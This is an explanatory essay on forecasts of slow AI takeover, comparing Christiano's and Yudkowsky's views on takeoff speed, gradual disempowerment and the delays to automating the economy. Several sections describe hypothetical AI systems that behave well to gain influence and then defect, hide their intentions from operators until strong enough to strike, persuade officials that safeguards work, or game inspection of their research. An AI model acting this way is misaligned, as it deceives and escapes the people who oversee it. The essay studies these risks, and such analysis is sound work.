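# Slow AI takeover: accounts in which people lose control years after AI runs the economy

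## What is being timed, and the terms of the dispute

In an AI takeover, artificial intelligence systems come to govern the world in place of people. In the version familiar from films, one powerful machine surprises its makers and overpowers everyone else within days. Some researchers expect a slower takeover, in which AI systems first do the work of firms, armies and ministries, many people get richer, and humans lose control only afterwards.

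Paul Christiano, who once led the OpenAI team that worked on making language models do what people intend, has written accounts of this kind since 2018. Much of that writing responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, who expects something closer to a sudden takeover. Christiano opens his 2022 list *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* by agreeing that powerful AI has a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues later argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose their influence without any AI revolt.

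All of them address the same question: once AI can do what people can do, how long will it be until people no longer decide what happens?

### Two clocks

The takeover interval is the calendar time from a named starting point to human disempowerment, and a figure for it means little unless the starting point is stated. One starting point is human-level AI, meaning AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work that people do, at comparable cost. Another is wide deployment, when AI systems do most of the work of running firms, infrastructure, armed forces and government offices. Wide deployment comes later because firms have to buy a capable system, regulators have to permit it, and somebody has to fit it into the work.

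Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, by the essayist Scott Alexander (June 2026), gives estimates for timing a loss of control both from AGI (artificial general intelligence) and from the point where AI does half the work. Alexander defines AGI as AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gives a 50% chance that AI will actually be doing half of those jobs within ten years of AGI, and a 25% chance that it will take under three. In the single scenario he finds most likely, AGI arrives in 2031, AI has automated more than half of all jobs by the late 2030s, and in the late 2030s or early 2040s people lose any realistic chance of stopping a hostile AI. That loss comes roughly a decade after AGI, but at most a few years after AI does half the work, and possibly at the same time.

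So even if AI runs the economy before a takeover, the takeover need not be decades away. Alexander notes that a capable enough AI could organise its own adoption. A company would sign a contract, and the AI would do the integration work that once required an IT department and outside specialists. Suppose this cut the time from human-level AI to wide deployment to two years, and people lost control six months later. AI would have been running the economy before the takeover, as in the slow accounts, and the takeover interval from human-level AI would be thirty months.

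The same forecaster can give different numbers depending on what is being timed. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Tom Davidson estimated how long AI would take to go from being able to do 20% of the cognitive tasks in the world economy to being able to do all of them, assuming that AGI arrives by 2100. He gave about a 50% chance that this would take less than three years. When he instead timed the move from AI being able to do 20% of AI research and development to being able to do all of it, the chance fell to about 30%. Both estimates reflect the same view of the technology. They differ because he expects AI research to be automated before the rest of the economy, so AI development would already be moving fast by the time AI could do 20% of all cognitive tasks.

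The interval ends in disempowerment, which here means a lasting loss of people's ability to command resources or influence outcomes, whether or not anyone dies. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of it. In relative disempowerment, people keep considerable wealth through ownership of capital or government payments, but their share of influence shrinks. The labour share, the part of national income paid to workers, falls toward zero while measured growth stays strong. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to secure basic needs in an economy with high measured output, for instance because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. A takeover is the narrower case in which AI systems end up governing, whether by force, fraud or legal means.

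Many forecasts end before disempowerment, at a "point of no return". Alexander defines this as the point at which people could no longer stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them. One possible reason is that AI already controls too much of government and the economy for people to coordinate a change of course. People might still hold every office then. A forecast that ends there will give a shorter interval than one that ends at disempowerment, even if both forecasters expect the same sequence of events.

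### Slow takeoff in growth rates

"Slow takeoff" describes how AI's abilities and the world's output grow, which is different from a slow takeover. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) gave the definition that most of the later debate uses: world output will double over some complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. It added a parallel condition, that an eight-year doubling will come before a two-year doubling.

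If output doubles in T years at a steady annual growth rate g, then (1 + g)^T = 2, so g = 2^(1/T) − 1. World output currently doubles about every 25 years, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an earlier Astral Codex Ten essay by Alexander on this debate.

| Output doubles in | Steady growth per year |
|---|---|
| 25 years (roughly the present pace) | 2.8% |
| 8 years | 9% |
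| 4 years | 19% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

The word "complete" in the definition means that the four years must be over before the one-year doubling starts. Without it, nearly every explosion would meet the definition, because any year in which output doubles lies inside some four-year stretch in which output at least doubles, provided output does not shrink over the other three years.

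In an invented example, world output grows by 10%, 15%, 22% and 33% in four successive years, slightly more than doubling, and then by 50%, 75% and 100% in the next three. This is a slow takeoff by Christiano's test, yet it takes only seven years from the first abnormal year to the end of the first one-year doubling. According to AI Impacts, the philosopher Nick Bostrom had earlier used "slow" for takeoffs lasting decades or centuries and "moderate" for those lasting months or years, so Christiano's slow takeoff would usually count as moderate on Bostrom's scale. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* complains, with some justice, that the word has come to mean smooth. A smooth takeoff can even finish sooner than an abrupt one, because useful AI is available earlier to speed up later progress.

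Christiano has never been sure that takeoff will be slow. Astral Codex Ten reported that at the time of the 2021 debate he gave fast takeoff about one chance in three. A commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, who had spoken with him a few days before, wrote that he now gives slow takeoff, by his own definition, only a 40% chance. This report is second-hand, but if it is accurate, the best-known defender of slow takeoff now thinks it is less likely than not.

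World output is also an imperfect gauge of how smoothly AI is improving. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* makes this point by splitting the economy into a part that AI drives and everything else. In a made-up example, the AI part starts at 0.05% of the economy and grows tenfold every year, while the rest grows at 3%. Total output then rises by about 3% in the first year, 7% in the second and 43% in the third, and nearly quadruples in the fourth. Output doesn't double over four years before it doubles in one, so the takeoff counts as "fast" under the test, even though the AI part grew at the same rate throughout.

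Some participants would drop the vocabulary altogether. Larsen, in *Thomas Larsen's Shortform*, calls the four-year threshold arbitrary and objects that "slow takeoff" carries unstated hopes, such as that the public will have woken up or that AI will be easier to control. He would rather ask how much time separates two named milestones, such as the automation of AI research and of nearly the whole economy. One commenter concedes that the names are bad but argues that the contrast between smooth and sharp progress has been a main source of disagreement for a decade, and that giving only dates would hide it. Larsen's approach is more useful for timing a takeover, but the smooth-or-sharp question still matters because it bears on whether weaker AI has time to spread before an AI capable of takeover exists.

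### Takeoff and takeover can come apart

Yudkowsky's side expects a single system to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in power large enough to dominate all other actors, before AI has changed the economy much. Ajeya Cotra, writing on Planned Obsolescence, gives the example of a six-month lead in AI that turns into a lead of centuries in weapons technology. Yudkowsky originally proposed that this would happen through recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own design, uses the gain to improve it further, and soon exceeds the world's ability to control it. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* adds that he later came to think this step unnecessary. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), an annotated transcript of their exchange, Yudkowsky says he mainly expects economic growth to stay at about 5% a year until everyone suddenly dies. A takeover of this kind can't be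 timed from wide deployment, because wide deployment never happens.

Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like* rejects that picture as a stereotype and describes a world that has already handed much of its work to AI. He expects useful AI to arrive before overpowering AI, for reasons covered in the next section. But he thinks a faster takeoff makes broad deployment less likely, and if takeoff is fast enough, he expects the same basic failures to play out inside an AI laboratory. A slow takeoff therefore makes a late takeover more likely but does not guarantee one.

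Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later founded the AI Futures Project, gives a counterexample in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*. A government requisitions the country's large computing centres and produces a human-level AI so big that it costs $10,000 per hour of thought. At that price it can replace hardly anyone and has little effect on the economy. But it predicts human behaviour well, and one copy is enough to persuade officials that its safeguards work and that its critics are paranoid. The point of no return passes early. Costs then fall slowly, shortages of computing hardware cause delays, and world output doubles over four years before it doubles in one. By Christiano's test the takeoff is slow, even though the contest for control ends before most of the growth happens.

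It also seems possible, at least on paper, for AI to be widely deployed without people losing control. In July 2026 Kokotajlo discussed Plan A, his proposal for a deliberate slowdown meant to spread AI's power widely and keep the process reversible. Under it, Rodriguez and Cox (2026) report, economic growth would still roughly double every year and only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s. That is close to wide deployment, at an unprecedented pace, under a plan designed to keep people in charge. Governments may be unable to carry it out, but the plan still illustrates that neither rapid growth nor mass automation is by definition a takeover.

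### Three endings

Accounts in which people lose control after AI is widely deployed disagree about how it happens. Christiano's *What failure looks like* describes a late revolt by influence-seeking systems, AI systems that behave well only as long as this wins them influence. They make themselves useful until society depends too heavily on automation to recover from a general breakdown, and then many of them fail or defect at about the same time. This could be violent or bloodless. Christiano imagines commanders who give an order and find that their automated forces ignore it.

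The same essay also describes a less dramatic way to lose control, which doesn't require any AI system to be waiting for a chance to take over. Firms and governments set AI to improve what they can measure, such as profits or reported crime. As the AI gets better at moving these figures, they become a worse measure of what people wanted, and human judgment eventually becomes too weak to correct the problem.

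Kulveit and colleagues describe a third route, through institutions such as states and companies. These have served people tolerably well partly because they needed people's labour and taxes. That reason weakens as AI supplies the labour and the tax base, even if each AI system does what its owner asks.

Some of these endings are easier to date than others. A revolt can be dated to the day orders stop working. Under the drift that Christiano describes, people may never generally agree that things have gone wrong, because incomes keep rising for a while and educated opinion stays divided over whether the trend is good. Kulveit and colleagues also expect prosperity to mask the shift. In such cases, dating the end of the takeover interval means judging when people could last have reversed course, and two observers who agree on every event might choose dates years apart.

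## Christiano's case that useful AI comes before AI that can overpower people

In *Takeoff speeds*, published in February 2018, Christiano argued that a slightly worse version of a machine is easier to work out than the machine itself, so before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will probably build one that is a little less intelligent. He thinks this lesser AI would already transform the world, bringing economic growth almost as fast and military power almost as great as the more intelligent one would. According to Astral Codex Ten, part of the essay revives older arguments by Robin Hanson, an economist who had debated Yudkowsky on the same question.

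Christiano argues that profit gives people a reason to build a less capable AI first. If a company could raise enough money to train an AI able to take over the world, then six months earlier it would almost certainly have been worthwhile for someone to raise half as much and train an AI that could transform the world but not take it over, because they would have had six months of enormous profits. He makes the same argument about military power. If the best AI would let its owner dominate everyone, a rival could have spent less, sooner, on a system that gave a fairly large military lead, and then used that lead to take the owner's assets.

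In his 2021 exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano extended this argument to AI that improves itself. He argued that if the final system could go from modest to overwhelming ability in a day, then years earlier there was a system that could have done it in a month, and that earlier system would have reached overwhelming ability first. This is less comforting than it sounds, because it replaces a very fast takeover by a very strong AI with a slower, earlier takeover by a weaker one.

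The argument also doesn't show how long before a better version a worse one would arrive. The six months is an illustration, and the gap could be ten years or a few hours. To estimate it, Christiano needs further premises about how quickly AI improves and what people do with it in the meantime.

### What the 2022 list adds

Many of those premises appear in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, which is partly a response to *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect catastrophe. Christiano warns that he mostly states his disagreements without argument, so his post is a good guide to what he believes about the sequence, but readers need the 2018 essay and the 2021 exchange for most of his reasons.

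Disagreement 2 concerns the kind of scenario Yudkowsky describes, in which an AI learns to make molecular nanotechnology, machines that build things atom by atom, and a single failure to control it rapidly leads to everyone's death. Christiano agrees that this would happen if someone magically handed humanity such an AI and humanity failed to align it, that is, to make it pursue what its developers intend, but he thinks the scenario is very unlikely in practice. He expects that by the time an AI could defeat people with nanotechnology, other, less capable AIs will either have killed them in more boring ways or have radically advanced human research. People die sooner in the first case, so only the second gives them more time.

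Christiano's third disagreement is that training would prevent a capable AI from keeping its ability secret until it was ready to strike. Developers train AI with gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a system's internal numbers so that it scores better on its tasks. If developers keep rewarding impressive work, gradient descent will weed out systems that hold back. So before an AI can develop nanotechnology, people will have seen AIs do slightly less impressive things. This adds a stage in which people can see roughly how capable AI has become and can sell what it makes.

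But people would learn much less about such systems' motives. Christiano says, in agreement 15, that beyond some level of ability a very wide range of motives would lead an AI to score well in training, because scoring well preserves its influence over the world. A system with bad motives would then do impressive work too. The premise is also weaker for skills that nobody scores. An AI under constant pressure to write good software has to show how well it can program, but not how well it could deceive a general.

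Disagreements 9 and 15 are about how developers will get from weak systems to strong ones. Christiano sees nothing in foreseeable training methods that would require a drastic jump from low to high intelligence, since developers can keep training as ability gradually rises. He also expects the first AI systems that transform the world to learn small tasks with quick feedback, then combine those skills in large collaborative projects. Many humans would take part at first, and AI would gradually take over more of the work. If he is right, AI ability will grow inside organisations full of people who can watch it fail at small tasks.

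The point about collaborative projects is probably a stronger reason to expect a long interval than the point about training. Ability could rise gradually during a single training run of a few months inside one company, and the public would then see no intermediate stage. A large engineering project involving hundreds of people is harder to speed up, because somebody has to divide up the work, check it and hand it over piece by piece.

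Disagreement 4 is about self-improvement. Yudkowsky appears to expect AI to improve itself extremely fast before it can make superhuman contributions to anything else. Christiano expects AI to improve AI as people do, through research and development, and to get better at this gradually, so there would be no particular moment when it becomes "smart enough to improve itself". In 2021 he described AI doubling the speed of all AI research, doubling it again perhaps six months later, and then again after another three months.

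Such a process can be smooth and still be over quickly. Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The total, 12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + ... months, never exceeds 24. Building chips and running experiments would delay real research, so this calculation is not a forecast. Still, removing the sharp threshold doesn't by itself make the process last decades, or even more than two years.

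Christiano's seventh disagreement is about what researchers could do with that time. He expects AI to help them in small ways, by proposing ideas and spotting problems, well before it can double the pace of AI research. Once it can do that, it should also be able to speed up alignment research greatly. If two years remained before an AI could overpower people, and AI made alignment research four times as productive throughout, researchers would get as much done in those two years as they would have in eight at the old pace.

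The value of AI help with alignment research depends on whether people can tell good research from bad. Yudkowsky doubts that humans could check what AI systems proposed. Christiano answers that checking is much easier than producing in virtually every field, and calls Yudkowsky's claim probably wrong and clearly overconfident. That may be true of most research but not of alignment research, since the AI producing the work might try to make it pass inspection without making it sound. Christiano also grants that AI help doesn't make the problem go away, because if people can't solve alignment, it isn't obvious why AIs would.

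Earlier systems might give people more calendar time in another way. Christiano says that aligned AI could use up the "free energy" that might otherwise have let an unaligned AI grow explosively. He doesn't say what this is, but easy profits and badly protected computers are plausible examples. If well-behaved AI systems have already taken the profits and secured the computers, a hostile newcomer has fewer resources to grow with. This works only if many of the earlier systems are well behaved, since otherwise they would help the newcomer.

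These premises mostly add time before human-level AI, while people use, study and learn from weaker systems. They lengthen the period between AI's first large effect on the world and a takeover, but they imply little about the time from human-level AI to takeover, and even less about how long people would stay in charge after wide deployment.

### Why the interval could still be short

The agreements in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* are views Christiano shares with Yudkowsky, and several of them suggest a short takeover interval. Agreement 8 comes closest to an estimate. Christiano thinks the broader intellectual world wildly overestimates how long AI will take to go from having a large impact on the world to making it unrecognisable. He thinks this is "more likely to be years than decades", with a real chance that it is months. This period doesn't match the takeover interval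 at either end, because AI could have a large impact well before it reaches human level, and people might still be in charge of an unrecognisable world. But if the whole transformation takes a few years, a takeover during it cannot come decades after it starts.

Christiano gives a reason for this speed in Agreement 10. He sees no strong technological hurdles right around human level, which is an arbitrary point on the scale of ability, and AI that reaches it will probably keep improving. If progress continues at its past rate, there will be little time between weak systems and very strong ones, and AI could go from doing a tiny minority of intellectual work to doing a large majority over a few years.

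For AI to go from 2% of all intellectual work to 80%, while humans produce as much as before, its output has to grow about 200-fold. That takes only between seven and eight doublings, or just under four years at one doubling every six months. For the first year and a half, AI would still be doing less than 15% of the work, and many people could reasonably think that not much was happening.

Agreement 7 is that there is a good chance of an abrupt "coup", in which AI systems permanently disempower people who have little opportunity to resist. Christiano complains that people keep reducing this risk to duller stories that suit them better. He says humans might speed up a coup by letting AI control killer robots, but that it seems to come less than a year sooner in a world with killer robots everywhere than in one where AI is "only involved in R&D".

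That remark may mean that AI could spread from the laboratory to weapons everywhere in under a year. It may instead mean that keeping AI from controlling robots would delay a coup by less than a year, which fits the rest of Christiano's sentence better. On either reading, the fact that AI has no military role today would give little assurance about next year. This is hard to reconcile with any account in which people hand over their armies slowly, one unit at a time.

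AI may not need physical deployment to take over. Christiano says in agreement 11 that if incredibly powerful unaligned AI systems were running on a server farm, there would be very little chance that humanity would keep meaningful control of its future. So although he expects AI to change the world before it can take over, he doesn't treat wide deployment as a prerequisite. A government that kept AI out of its ministries and armed forces would still be in danger from such systems running in data centres.

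Christiano argues in his list of disagreements that useful early systems do much to lengthen the interval before AI can overpower people, but his list of agreements includes drawbacks to these systems. He expects that companies will be able to build valuable AI products, satisfy customers and make money without solving alignment, so nothing will force anyone to solve it until it is too late. He also expects no strong consensus about catastrophic risk until existing systems already pose a meaningful existential risk each year, so people might get several years of warning but spend them arguing about the risk.

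Christiano therefore expects a long interval only by comparison with Yudkowsky. He expects years of transformation but considers months a serious possibility, and he gives no figure for the time from human-level AI to disempowerment. He is more confident that intermediate systems will exist than that they will last. In disagreement 10, he says Yudkowsky's claims about speed are probably wrong, but he finds the more detailed claims, such as those about hard thresholds, much more implausible. Someone who accepted every item on Christiano's list could consistently expect a takeover within two years of human-level AI.

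### Chimpanzees and sharp gains

Yudkowsky denies that weaker AI has to matter much before AI can overpower people. His main evidence is human evolution. He estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the brain technology that humans have, but less than 10% of the effect on the environment. Evolution selected human ancestors for chipping handaxes and outwitting one another, and the resulting brain was general enough to build nuclear plants. Since natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, he infers that a small change in design can produce a very large and broad gain in ability.

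The 2018 essay had already argued that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, so it is no surprise that they are nearly useless. Traits that a process optimises tend to improve smoothly, while other traits can change abruptly. AI developers want usefulness, so if general reasoning helps a lot, they will add it as early as they can, even if the result is slower or more expensive. The 2022 list adds that people can deliberately shape AI training, so animal breeding is a closer comparison than natural selection.

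Yudkowsky calls this an argument from ignorance. He says Christiano identifies a difference between evolution and engineering, then goes back to assuming progress will be smooth without showing that the difference makes it so. The objection has some merit, because developers don't always optimise directly for usefulness either. They trained the early large language models to predict text, and much of the models' usefulness was a by-product. But Yudkowsky relies heavily on evolution, where nobody was trying to build or sell the intermediate versions. Evolution shows that a small change in a brain can have enormous consequences, but not that a well-funded industry would miss every intermediate stage.

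The same case is also hard to translate into calendar time. Yudkowsky notes that humans took about 10,000 years, a very short time for evolution, to go from being mediocre at improving their own mental systems to being barely able to build AI. He suggests that the corresponding step for AI might take a month or an hour. Christiano has the stronger argument, if the speed of research can be measured at all, which Yudkowsky doubts. Cultural change overtook biological evolution as soon as it became as fast as evolution. AI should likewise overtake human researchers when the two are about equally fast, and at that point AI might still need a year to double in ability.

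### Thresholds and secrets

Yudkowsky also argues that smooth changes can have abrupt results, using a nuclear reactor as his example. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, which may split further atoms. The multiplication factor is the average number of neutrons in the next generation for each one in the present generation. At 0.999, a chain that starts with one neutron produces about a thousand on average before dying out, while at 1.001 the average number in each generation keeps growing. Yudkowsky grants that an almost self-sustaining pile of uranium existed before the first self-sustaining one, but only an hour before.

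The comparison is a good guide to whether growth continues but a poor one to its speed. If each generation has 1.001 times as many neutrons as the last, the number takes about 693 generations to double. That would be 29 days if a generation lasted an hour, and almost 58 years if it lasted a month, as a cycle of designing and testing a new AI might. A larger gain per cycle would shorten this a great deal, so the length of the interval depends on how much each cycle gains and how long it takes.

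*Foom and doom 1* argues that anyone who expects a smooth takeoff must name some obstacle that takes correspondingly long to remove. One commenter there suggests computing power, and uses the Go program AlphaZero to estimate its effect. Each tenfold increase in computing power raised AlphaZero's play by roughly two to four standard deviations on the scale of human players. Going from a skilled human level to a strongly superhuman one, 5.5 standard deviations higher, would then take 30 to 300 times as much computing power. If a developer's computing power grew fourfold a year (an invented figure), this would take between two and a half and just over four years. The commenter expects smaller returns in practice, which would lengthen the wait, but better algorithms would shorten it.

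A comment on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* describes a mixture of the two pictures, in which AI improves gradually and predictably until it can do research on its own, then jumps to superintelligence unless someone interrupts it. Christiano would then be right that useful systems come first, but the time from human-level AI to takeover could still be very short.

A more troubling threshold is the point at which an AI would choose to act against its operators. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that can hide 95% of the meaning of its actions from them. To avoid being caught, it does nothing suspicious. A slightly more capable successor can hide everything, so it strikes. Behaviour changes suddenly even though ability rose smoothly. Christiano's point about training does little to address this case, because neither system has to hide how good it is at its job. In reply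 to a related argument in *AGI Ruin*, he says that researchers can study this kind of deception in advance. Perhaps they can, but he agrees with Yudkowsky that they have to get alignment right on the first critical try. With this threshold, people would still have years of useful AI, but those years would end abruptly, much like in the coup in agreement 7.

Yudkowsky objects that the argument from profit leaves no room for secrets. The Wright brothers' aeroplane and the first atomic pile were odd prototypes within much larger fields. Somebody might likewise spend $1 billion on the decisive approach to AI before anyone else had spent $100 million on it, even if a trillion dollars were going into other kinds of AI research. He cites AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that made a sudden leap at Go. Christiano answers that Go progress jumped because a large laboratory entered a field of individual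 programmers, and that nobody can repeat this against an industry that has invested trillions. He accepts that this reasoning moves his view closer to Yudkowsky's if total spending jumps from $100 billion to $1 trillion within a year. But heavy spending makes a neglected approach less likely without ruling it out, because an industry can put money into one method and overlook a better one.

### Permission to use it

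Yudkowsky doubts that weaker AI would change the economy much, even if it exists for years. He thinks legal restrictions limit the economy more than a lack of intelligence does. In 2021 he said that people can already design a vaccine in a day but then wait years for permission to sell it. Laws that forbid building houses will also stop AI from building them, he argues, and flawless machine translation won't open borders to workers. A company about to end the world with AI could use the same technology to make a true self-driving car, but everyone would be dead a few years before regulators approved it. He thinks any AI able to overcome all these obstacles would already be dangerous.

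Christiano replied by listing things AI could help people make, including factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment and power lines. He thought some governments might refuse to build, but that it was unlikely all of them would. He also thought AI could reach a few hundred billion dollars a year in revenue just by redirecting existing technology research. Wide adoption needn't involve many companies, in his view, and he imagined Google and its peers growing to 10–20% of the American economy.

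Yudkowsky's objection is strong for medicine and housing but much weaker for software, chip design and AI research, where a company can often start using AI without anyone's permission. AI could therefore well become useful before it becomes dangerous, but it is less likely to be widely deployed by then. People could lose control when AI has transformed laboratories and data centres but hardly changed hospitals and building sites.

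Barriers to using AI could also make the eventual change more sudden. Christiano said a hard takeoff was very likely if people, for reasons unrelated to AI's ability, refused or were unable to use it to speed up AI research, and then one day became willing. AI would have kept improving in the meantime, so its effects would arrive all at once.

### Two years, none or ten

A commenter under the 2022 post, whose picture of AI was close to Yudkowsky's, expected dangerous AI to come from model-based reinforcement learning, in which a system learns how its surroundings work and uses this to plan. The commenter thought large language models were a different and safer path. Once model-based reinforcement learning received a very large share of the field's attention and investment, it seemed entirely plausible to the commenter that it could produce an out-of-control AI able to destroy the world within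 a couple of years. A gap of zero years seemed just as plausible, because one team might solve the remaining problems while few people were watching. Ten years seemed implausibly long.

Another reader thought Christiano would accept a couple of years, and quoted agreement 8. This reader had at first thought the post was gradualist throughout. But Christiano had explained in the comments that he expected slow progress mainly before AI has a large impact, and fast progress after that. He gave about a 40% chance of that large impact by 2040.

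The first commenter pointed out that the two were timing different things. In 2022, language models already received a very large share of the field's attention but added roughly nothing to world output. Researchers' attention may therefore come years before AI's effect on the world, and a timeline that starts with the first would be longer by those years. The commenter cared about attention because a crowded field makes its easy discoveries early and then advances in small steps, whereas a neglected one can produce several large advances before others notice.

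A third participant expected people to turn language models into agents by improving their step-by-step reasoning, and developers have since done roughly that. If this is the path to dangerous AI, many people were already working on it by 2022, and more than four years had passed by December 2026, which is longer than "a couple". The gap could still be zero if the danger comes from an approach that few people are working on now.

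## Why automating the economy could take years

Even after human-level AI exists, people would have to integrate it into firms, decide who is liable for its mistakes, and build the chips, power plants and robots it needs before it could be widely deployed. These delays also affect how long AI systems would need human workers, and so how soon a hostile system could turn on those workers without losing labor it depends on.

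It is hard even to tell when AI can do a job. GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam. But Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, quoted in the essay *Lab vs. Life*, argue that the exam mostly tests recall of legal knowledge, which is what language models are best at, and that their scores are weak evidence of whether they could practise law.

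The Remote Labor Index comes closer to real work. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in an October 2025 paper of the same name. It gives AI agents freelance projects that clients paid for and measures how often the AI's result is at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

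That is a very fast rise on a demanding test, since a project with one serious flaw fails. But the test covers freelance projects that people can do remotely, where the client has already decided what to ask for and nobody has to run a machine, manage staff or keep the same customer happy for years. Clients who hire an AI with a 41% success rate also can't know in advance which projects will succeed, so they have to check all of them. Even a score of 100% wouldn't show how many clients would use the AI.

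### Fitting AI into firms

The World Economic Forum's *The latest technology isn't enough* (2019) retells the economist Paul David's account of how factories took decades to benefit from electricity. Managers rushed to electrify in the late nineteenth century but saw no notable gains for more than thirty years, because they had added electric power to factories laid out for steam. The gains accelerated just before 1920, as firms reorganised, and electrification accounted for half of all productivity growth in manufacturing during the 1920s. According to an IMF article (2025), AI is also likely to need new kinds of organisation before it reaches its full potential.

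Narayanan and Kapoor generalise from such cases in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025). They distinguish inventing AI methods from developing products, deciding to use them, and changing organisations, laws and norms to make them useful. Each stage has its own speed limit, so they expect transformative effects to take decades. They also distrust headline adoption figures. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but most used it rarely, and it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours.

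Research on computer vision also suggests that automation could take years. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* describes a cost model in which firms quickly automate the tasks where AI already pays for itself. Automation then slows until someone finds a new business model or AI becomes much cheaper. Even Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has called adoption "surprisingly slow" given what is possible, according to The Irish Times' *Why do politicians want AI to go faster?* (2026). The article adds that technology leaders have something to sell.

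In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, expects much less delay. He thinks AI that can do everything a skilled employee does will spread more like an influx of skilled workers than like cars or trains. He also notes that people took up generative AI faster than the personal computer or the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that a chatbot costs far less to try than a computer did, and that its adoption may have been slower when measured by hours of use. Hours are the better measure here, because wide deployment is about who does the work. But hours from 2024 are weak evidence about human-level AI, since low use may have reflected how little those systems could do.

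More intelligence should shorten this delay more than any of the others. A human-level AI could, as Alexander notes, organise much of its own adoption, whereas an electric motor couldn't redesign the factory around itself. New firms can also skip reorganisation by starting with AI workers, and *Lab vs. Life* suggests that they might outcompete cautious rivals. Two obstacles would remain, because much of what a firm knows is secret or exists only in its employees' habits, and the managers who would have to approve the change may lose from it.

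Some of the historical delay also came from developing the technology, which would happen before human-level AI and so shouldn't be added to the time after it. *Lab vs. Life* contrasts Waymo, which has worked on self-driving cars for about twenty years, with AlphaZero, the chess and Go program that surpassed every human at chess after three hours of playing against itself. Waymo had to test each stage on real roads, but most of those twenty years went into making the cars able to drive. By the time AI can do nearly all cognitive work, it will already have learned whatever it needed to learn from practice.

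### Rules, trials and liability

Legal delays can persist even after everyone agrees that the technology works. Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, gives the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the enormous cost of not modernising it. They argue that many limits on AI lie outside the AI system, so the system can't remove them by improving its own design.

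Some of the caution that slows automation is reasonable. A tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in tests by its maker, the medical software company Epic, but it missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. A better AI would make fewer mistakes, but people would still have to test it to confirm that. For a regulator to be 95% confident that a system causes a fatal accident less than once in a million operations, the system would have to complete about three million operations without one. A more intelligent system would need just as many, although running a thousand copies side by side would complete them sooner.

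Drug trials are harder to speed up. If a trial has to follow patients for five years, it takes five years whether a person or an AI designed the drug. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that trials are the bottleneck, then ask whether computer simulations could replace some of the testing and how regulators might change their procedures. AI could help with the simulations, but a legislature or agency would have to accept the results, which could happen quickly or never.

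Binder thinks that regulation will slow deployment but probably won't stop it, since an automated economy could be built almost anywhere. If one American state bans the robots, the factories move to another, and if the United States holds back while China doesn't, China ends up with the larger industrial base. *How fast is post-AGI growth*, Forethought's interview with Binder, also presents competition as the reason restraint is unstable. This is a good argument about steel and drones, because a country that falls behind in producing them may be unable to defend itself. It is weaker for hospitals and courts, because countries don't lose wars by failing to automate them. Regulation could therefore keep people in many ordinary jobs without much slowing the industries on which military power depends.

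### Chips and electricity

Each AI worker needs computing hardware, and chip factories take years to build. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) guesses that once investors see the potential of AI, world spending on computing will double about every three years. He bases this on the growth of the chip industry, the time needed to build a chip factory, and how fast countries have expanded munitions production in wartime.

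But better software can get more work out of existing chips. Davidson estimates that the efficiency of AI algorithms was already doubling about once a year. If both rates held for five years, the number of AI workers at a given level of ability could grow about a hundredfold, with extra hardware spending accounting for only a threefold increase. More intelligence speeds up software progress most of all, so a shortage of chips would limit the number of AI workers much less than the slow pace of construction suggests.

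Binder modelled what would happen if AGI, by which he means AI able to do human work at a competitive cost, arrived today. In his model, electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again, because the industry is already large and needs a lot of equipment to expand. AI might find better designs for power plants or ways to waste less power, but somebody would still have to make and install the turbines and cables.

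However, a shortage of equipment would not prevent a large early change. In Davidson's model, unlimited AI workers could raise world output about sixfold without additional machines or buildings, though he calls this estimate a wild guess. If it is even roughly right, the economy could become unfamiliar to people before any new power stations open.

### Robots and the factories that make them

Automating physical work requires robots, and manufacturers made few suitable ones in 2025. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that they produced about 16,000 humanoid robots that year. Output was doubling every six months, but most of these robots were for research and marketing. Manufacturers also made about 570,000 robotic arms, a mature product whose output was doubling every eight years.

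Denain and Rivière, of the research group Epoch AI, ask what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work and demand for them exploded. A new factory would take six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries, though Western firms could convert a car plant in six to ten months. The scarcest parts would be reducers, the gearboxes that let a small motor move a heavy limb. Current world production would support about 500,000 humanoid robots a year, even if no other industry used any reducers.

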